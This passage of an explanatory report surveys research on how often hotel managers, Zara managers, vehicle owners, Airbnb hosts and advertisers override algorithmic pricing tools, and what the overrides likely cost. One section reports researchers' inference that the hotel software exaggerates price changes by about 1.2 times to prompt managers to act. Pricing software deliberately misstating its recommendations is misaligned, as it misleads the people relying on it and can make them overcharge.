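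- enter $11 and investigate only if necessary: 24 − c/2

Investigating first is better once c falls below 50 cents. A search agent could bring the cost down that far by collecting recent sale prices, faults and alternatives in a few seconds. Ivy would then know her limit before she bid and have one less reason to raise it later. The agent could do this without placing any orders. It would help most with things like watches, where much of the uncertainty is about condition and market price, and less with a lamp whose value depends on whether she likes how it looks.

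## Pricing tools for sellers and advertisers: how often users override them

Unlike a bidder on eBay, a hotel manager who uses pricing software gets a proposed price that she can reject, and researchers can count how often she does. But the count depends on whether the proposed price takes effect when she does nothing. If she forgets about a room, last month's price may stay in place whatever the software recommends, whereas eBay's software keeps bidding for someone who has forgotten about the auction.

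### Hotel managers who seldom change a price

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied about 14 months of records from nine family-run hotels with around 50 rooms each. An outside company's software recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, using bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. The manager could accept the recommendation with one click, type in a different price on another screen, or leave the old price unchanged.

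Recommendations changed about once every seven days, but prices changed only about once every 35 days. In the full records, managers who changed a price set it to exactly the recommended amount about 67% of the time. The share was 84% when the previous price had also matched a recommendation, but those cases overrepresent managers who tend to copy recommendations.

The override rate is between 16% and 33% if only typed-in prices count as overrides, and far higher if ignoring a new recommendation also counts. Even when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% since the last price change, the manager had only a little over an 11% chance of acting on any given day.

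Effort explains this better than distrust. The size of the records implies that each hotel had roughly 1,500 prices to keep up to date on a given day, and pricing was a small part of the manager's job. These managers also copied the recommendation 95% of the time when it had moved by more than 10%, though a distrustful manager would check big changes most closely. Garcia and colleagues suggest that a large change gets the attention of managers who are otherwise too busy to look, and who then copy the recommendation.

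Managers may also distrust the recommendations. When they set their own price, they changed it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues infer that the software exaggerates price changes by a factor of about 1.2 to get managers to act. If its information justified raising a €100 room to €110, it would recommend about €112, and a manager who copied that would overcharge by about €2. But the researchers never saw the algorithm. They inferred the exaggeration from managers' behavior and a model of how managers and the software respond to each other, so overly cautious managers could have produced similar data.

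In the same model, letting the software set every price would cut the loss from mispricing by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, compared with never changing prices. The existing arrangement cut it by only 1% to 3%. These percentages are of the loss, not of revenue. About 80% of the gain comes from changing prices more often. The gain is smallest at hotels where most of the useful information is local and only the manager can find it.

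No hotel in the study tried full delegation. Some pricing companies offer partial delegation, in which the software changes prices on its own within a range and needs a person's approval to go outside it. eBay bidders do something similar when they set a maximum bid.

### Clearance sales at Zara

Managers at the clothing chain Zara had to look at their prices every week, and they overrode the software far more often. For each group of products in a clearance sale, the software recommended the price that would bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale. Managers of countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the tool but could change any price, while managers of franchise countries could ignore it.

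Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that during the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where the company owned its stores overrode 39% of recommendations, and franchise managers overrode 54%. Most overrides were deeper price cuts. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged.

These managers had little reason to distrust the tool's aim, because their own bonuses depended on revenue. They seem to have followed an old rule of thumb of cutting a price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At €40 it would sell 70 and take in €2,800, while at €25 it would sell all of them and take in €2,500. A manager focused on clearing stock will prefer €25, even though it brings in less.

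The records fit this account. For each extra week that the stock was likely to last, the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point in both kinds of country. Managers also tended to merge price groups, which left them with fewer decisions. When a product range had one more price group than usual, own-store managers were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-store managers, who all worked at headquarters, felt they had to prove themselves when the work got harder.

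In summer 2011 Zara began to show managers on screen how much revenue they had earned so far relative to the value of their original stock. This had no detectable effect. A year later it added each manager's figure from the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers. If they had been overriding because they had information the software lacked, seeing last year's figure should not have made much difference.

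The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since Zara changed every country's screen at once and own-store managers had helped design the changes. Among franchise managers, adherence rose by 15 points for those who had followed the software least and fell by 5 for those who had followed it most, but some movement toward the middle would happen by chance.

The main evidence that the overrides cost money is a 2008 pilot in two countries, where the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013 as managers followed the tool more closely, but other things changed in those years. Nobody has measured what individual overrides earned or lost, and some of them may have been right.

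### Vehicle owners who lost control of the price

The best evidence for overrides comes from a marketplace where people rent out their own vehicles. Owners had always set their own prices, and about 70% changed a price no more than once a month. The platform wanted to set prices itself. *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) reports a two-month experiment with 1,218 owners. The platform randomly gave some owners a price they couldn't change, gave others a price they could raise or lower by up to 30%, and let the rest keep setting their own.

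By the end, 54.6% of the owners with the 30% option had kept the platform's price, 41.8% had raised it, and 3.6% had lowered it. Owners who did nothing accepted the platform's price by default, and most had rarely changed their prices before, so some of the 54.6% may not have made a decision.

Owners who couldn't change the price responded in other ways. About 39% of owners with no control over the price left the platform during the experiment, compared with 24% of those with partial control and about 9% of those with full control. Owners in both of the centrally priced groups also offered their vehicles less often and canceled more bookings. A count of overrides would not have included these responses, and it would have been zero for the group with no control.

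Among owners who stayed, revenue was 53.2% higher with no control over prices and 51.4% higher with partial control than in the group that set its own prices. If owners who left earn nothing and those who stayed keep earning at the same rate, the gains across each whole group fall to about 2% with no control and about 26% with partial control.

Higher revenue didn't necessarily make an owner better off either. The software mostly lowered prices, so vehicles spent much more time on the road. Suppose Mia used to rent out her car for 10 hours a week at $10 an hour, and her hours and revenue change by the average amounts in the experiment. Her weekly profit then depends on what each rented hour costs her in wear, cleaning and trouble:

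| Cost per rented hour | Mia sets the price | Platform sets the price | Platform sets it, Mia can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $70.00 | $82.70 | $91.40 |
| $5 | $50.00 | $35.70 | $51.40 |

An owner with no control over the price is worse off once an hour costs her more than about $3.94, and with partial control that limit rises to about $5.14. The platform can't observe these costs, so an owner who raises the price adds information that the software lacks.

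Filippas and colleagues couldn't observe the costs directly either. They point out that revenue per mile fell by 36% for owners with no control over prices and by 23% for those with partial control. Some owners may also have left because they disliked losing control of their vehicle, regardless of what it earned. The researchers think this less likely because new and long-standing owners reacted similarly, but new owners can resent losing control too.

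The platform then introduced partial control for everyone in that market. Revenue rose by an estimated 12% to 20% compared with the same season a year earlier, though the lowest estimate is not statistically significant. The gain was smaller than in the experiment, probably because the experiment's cheaper vehicles had taken customers from owners who still set their own prices. Over the next 15 months, owners set prices an average of 3% to 6% above the platform's.

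### Hosts who never turn the tool on

Airbnb hosts must choose to use the site's free Smart Pricing tool before they can override it. Foroughifar (2025), in *The Challenges of Deploying an Algorithmic Pricing Tool*, a study with Nitin Mehta, reports that few hosts adopted it. Airbnb had aimed the tool especially at hosts who rarely changed their prices, but they were the least likely to adopt it. The study considers two explanations: the effort of adopting the tool and hosts' low expectations of it.

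Both fit the hotel evidence, where people who had no time for pricing also had no time to supervise the software. Low expectations can also persist, because a host who never tries the tool doesn't find out what it would have earned. Some hosts may have lost a good deal of income this way. According to Tech Brew (2021), research by Param Vir Singh found that Smart Pricing narrowed the earnings gap between Black and white hosts by 71% among those who used it. But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt it, so the overall gap grew. An Airbnb spokesperson said the number of active US listings using the tool had risen by more than 50% in three years, but did not say what share of hosts use it.

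Other hosts may have been right not to use Airbnb's pricing algorithm. Airbnb takes a percentage of each booking, so it gains from higher revenue even when the extra income doesn't make up for the host's added cleaning and time. Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, estimates that the effort and difficulty of setting prices cost Airbnb sellers up to 15% of their profit, but finds that the platform's algorithm doesn't solve the problem because it leaves out the value of hosts' time. Huang proposes letting the platform decide how prices vary from day to day while hosts set the general level. The 30% option in the vehicle experiment worked similarly.

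Airbnb's more recent advice to hosts is no clearer about its aims. Rental Scale-Up's 2026 trade article *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model* notes that the company promotes its recommendations as a way to appear in more searches. For example, listings that added a weekly discount appeared in 22% more searches, but a host who offers a discount and gets more views doesn't necessarily earn more.

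### Advertisers who set a target

In online advertising, software now makes most of the decisions that an eBay bidder makes herself. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the usual division of work, in which the advertiser sets a total budget and a target return, the value she wants for each dollar spent. The software estimates what each chance to show an ad is worth and chooses every bid to get as much total value as it can within those limits.

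In older systems with manual bidding, the advertiser fixes the bid, and on some platforms the software is not allowed to change it. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that these platforms have to control spending in another way, such as by keeping the advertiser out of some auctions. The advertiser chooses the amount and the software chooses when to bid, which is the reverse of eBay's proxy bidding.

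Unlike a maximum bid, a return target applies only to the average return across all spending. Suppose an advertiser asks for $4 in sales per dollar spent. The first $50 of ads would bring in $300 of sales, and another $50 would bring in $100. The software buys both, because $400 in sales for $100 of spending meets the target exactly. If the advertiser keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, she makes $70 on the first $50 of ads and loses $10 on the second. A target of $6 would stop the software after the first $50.

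An advertiser who raises her target for this reason is using private information about her profit margin. She could also be making a mistake, because the value of an ad may become known only some time after the auction. If $150 of the $400 in sales arrives a few days late, she at first sees a return of $2.50 per dollar and may tighten a target that was working as intended. A third possible reason is that she distrusts the software that spends her budget, since the company that sells the ads may also run it. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) studies another possible motive, which is that she could gain by reporting a target that isn't her real one.

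*Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls automated bidding the prevalent way to manage advertising campaigns. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives some reasons, including that firms often fix a budget in advance anyway and find it hard to say what a click is worth. Advertisers can also check more easily whether the software met a target than whether it maximized their profit.

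There appear to be no public figures on the share of advertisers who use automated bidding or on how often they change their targets. Advertising platforms could measure both from their own logs. They could also compare changes made before the late sales arrived with changes made afterwards, which would help separate mistaken changes from those based on better information.

### Which overrides paid

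None of these studies measured the profit from individual overrides, so the evidence is indirect:

| What users did | Most likely reason | Probable effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Zara managers cut prices further | Error, from an old habit | Lowered it |
| Hotel managers left old prices in place | Effort | Lowered it |
| Hotel managers typed in their own price | Private information | Unclear |
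| Vehicle owners raised the platform's price | Private information about costs | Raised it |
| Airbnb hosts never adopted the tool | Effort or low expectations | Different for different hosts |
| Advertisers changed a target | Unknown | Unknown |

In the two centrally priced groups, vehicle owners with partial control earned about 1% less revenue than those with no control, but for about 15% fewer rented hours. They were better off unless an hour cost them almost nothing. The comparison is not exact because it covers only owners who stayed, and more of those with high costs had probably left the group with no control.

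The hotel managers' own prices are harder to judge. Garcia and colleagues assume in their model that a manager who makes the effort learns something true about demand, so the model can't show whether she was mistaken. They also treat leaving a price alone as a reasonable choice for a busy manager, because it saves her time for other work even though the hotel may earn less.

### How far sellers resemble bidders

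Sellers set prices repeatedly to make money, while most auction buyers bid occasionally for something they want to have. Practice alone may not be enough to teach sellers when to step in. Bidders in the laboratory adjusted to the closing rule within 18 rounds, but Zara's managers, who set prices every week, kept to their old rule until they could compare their results with the previous year's, a comparison that someone who buys one camera on eBay can't make.

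A seller's mistakes are also easier to identify than a bidder's. If a price cut brings in less revenue and saves no costs, the seller has lost money. But when Carol raises her maximum from $100 to $120, only she can say whether the camera is worth that much to her, and she may not be sure.

Override rates can't be compared with the 38% of eBay bidders who revised a maximum in October 2000, because those bidders were changing limits they had set themselves. The hotel figures come from clients that had used the software for a long time, so they leave out any that tried it and gave up.
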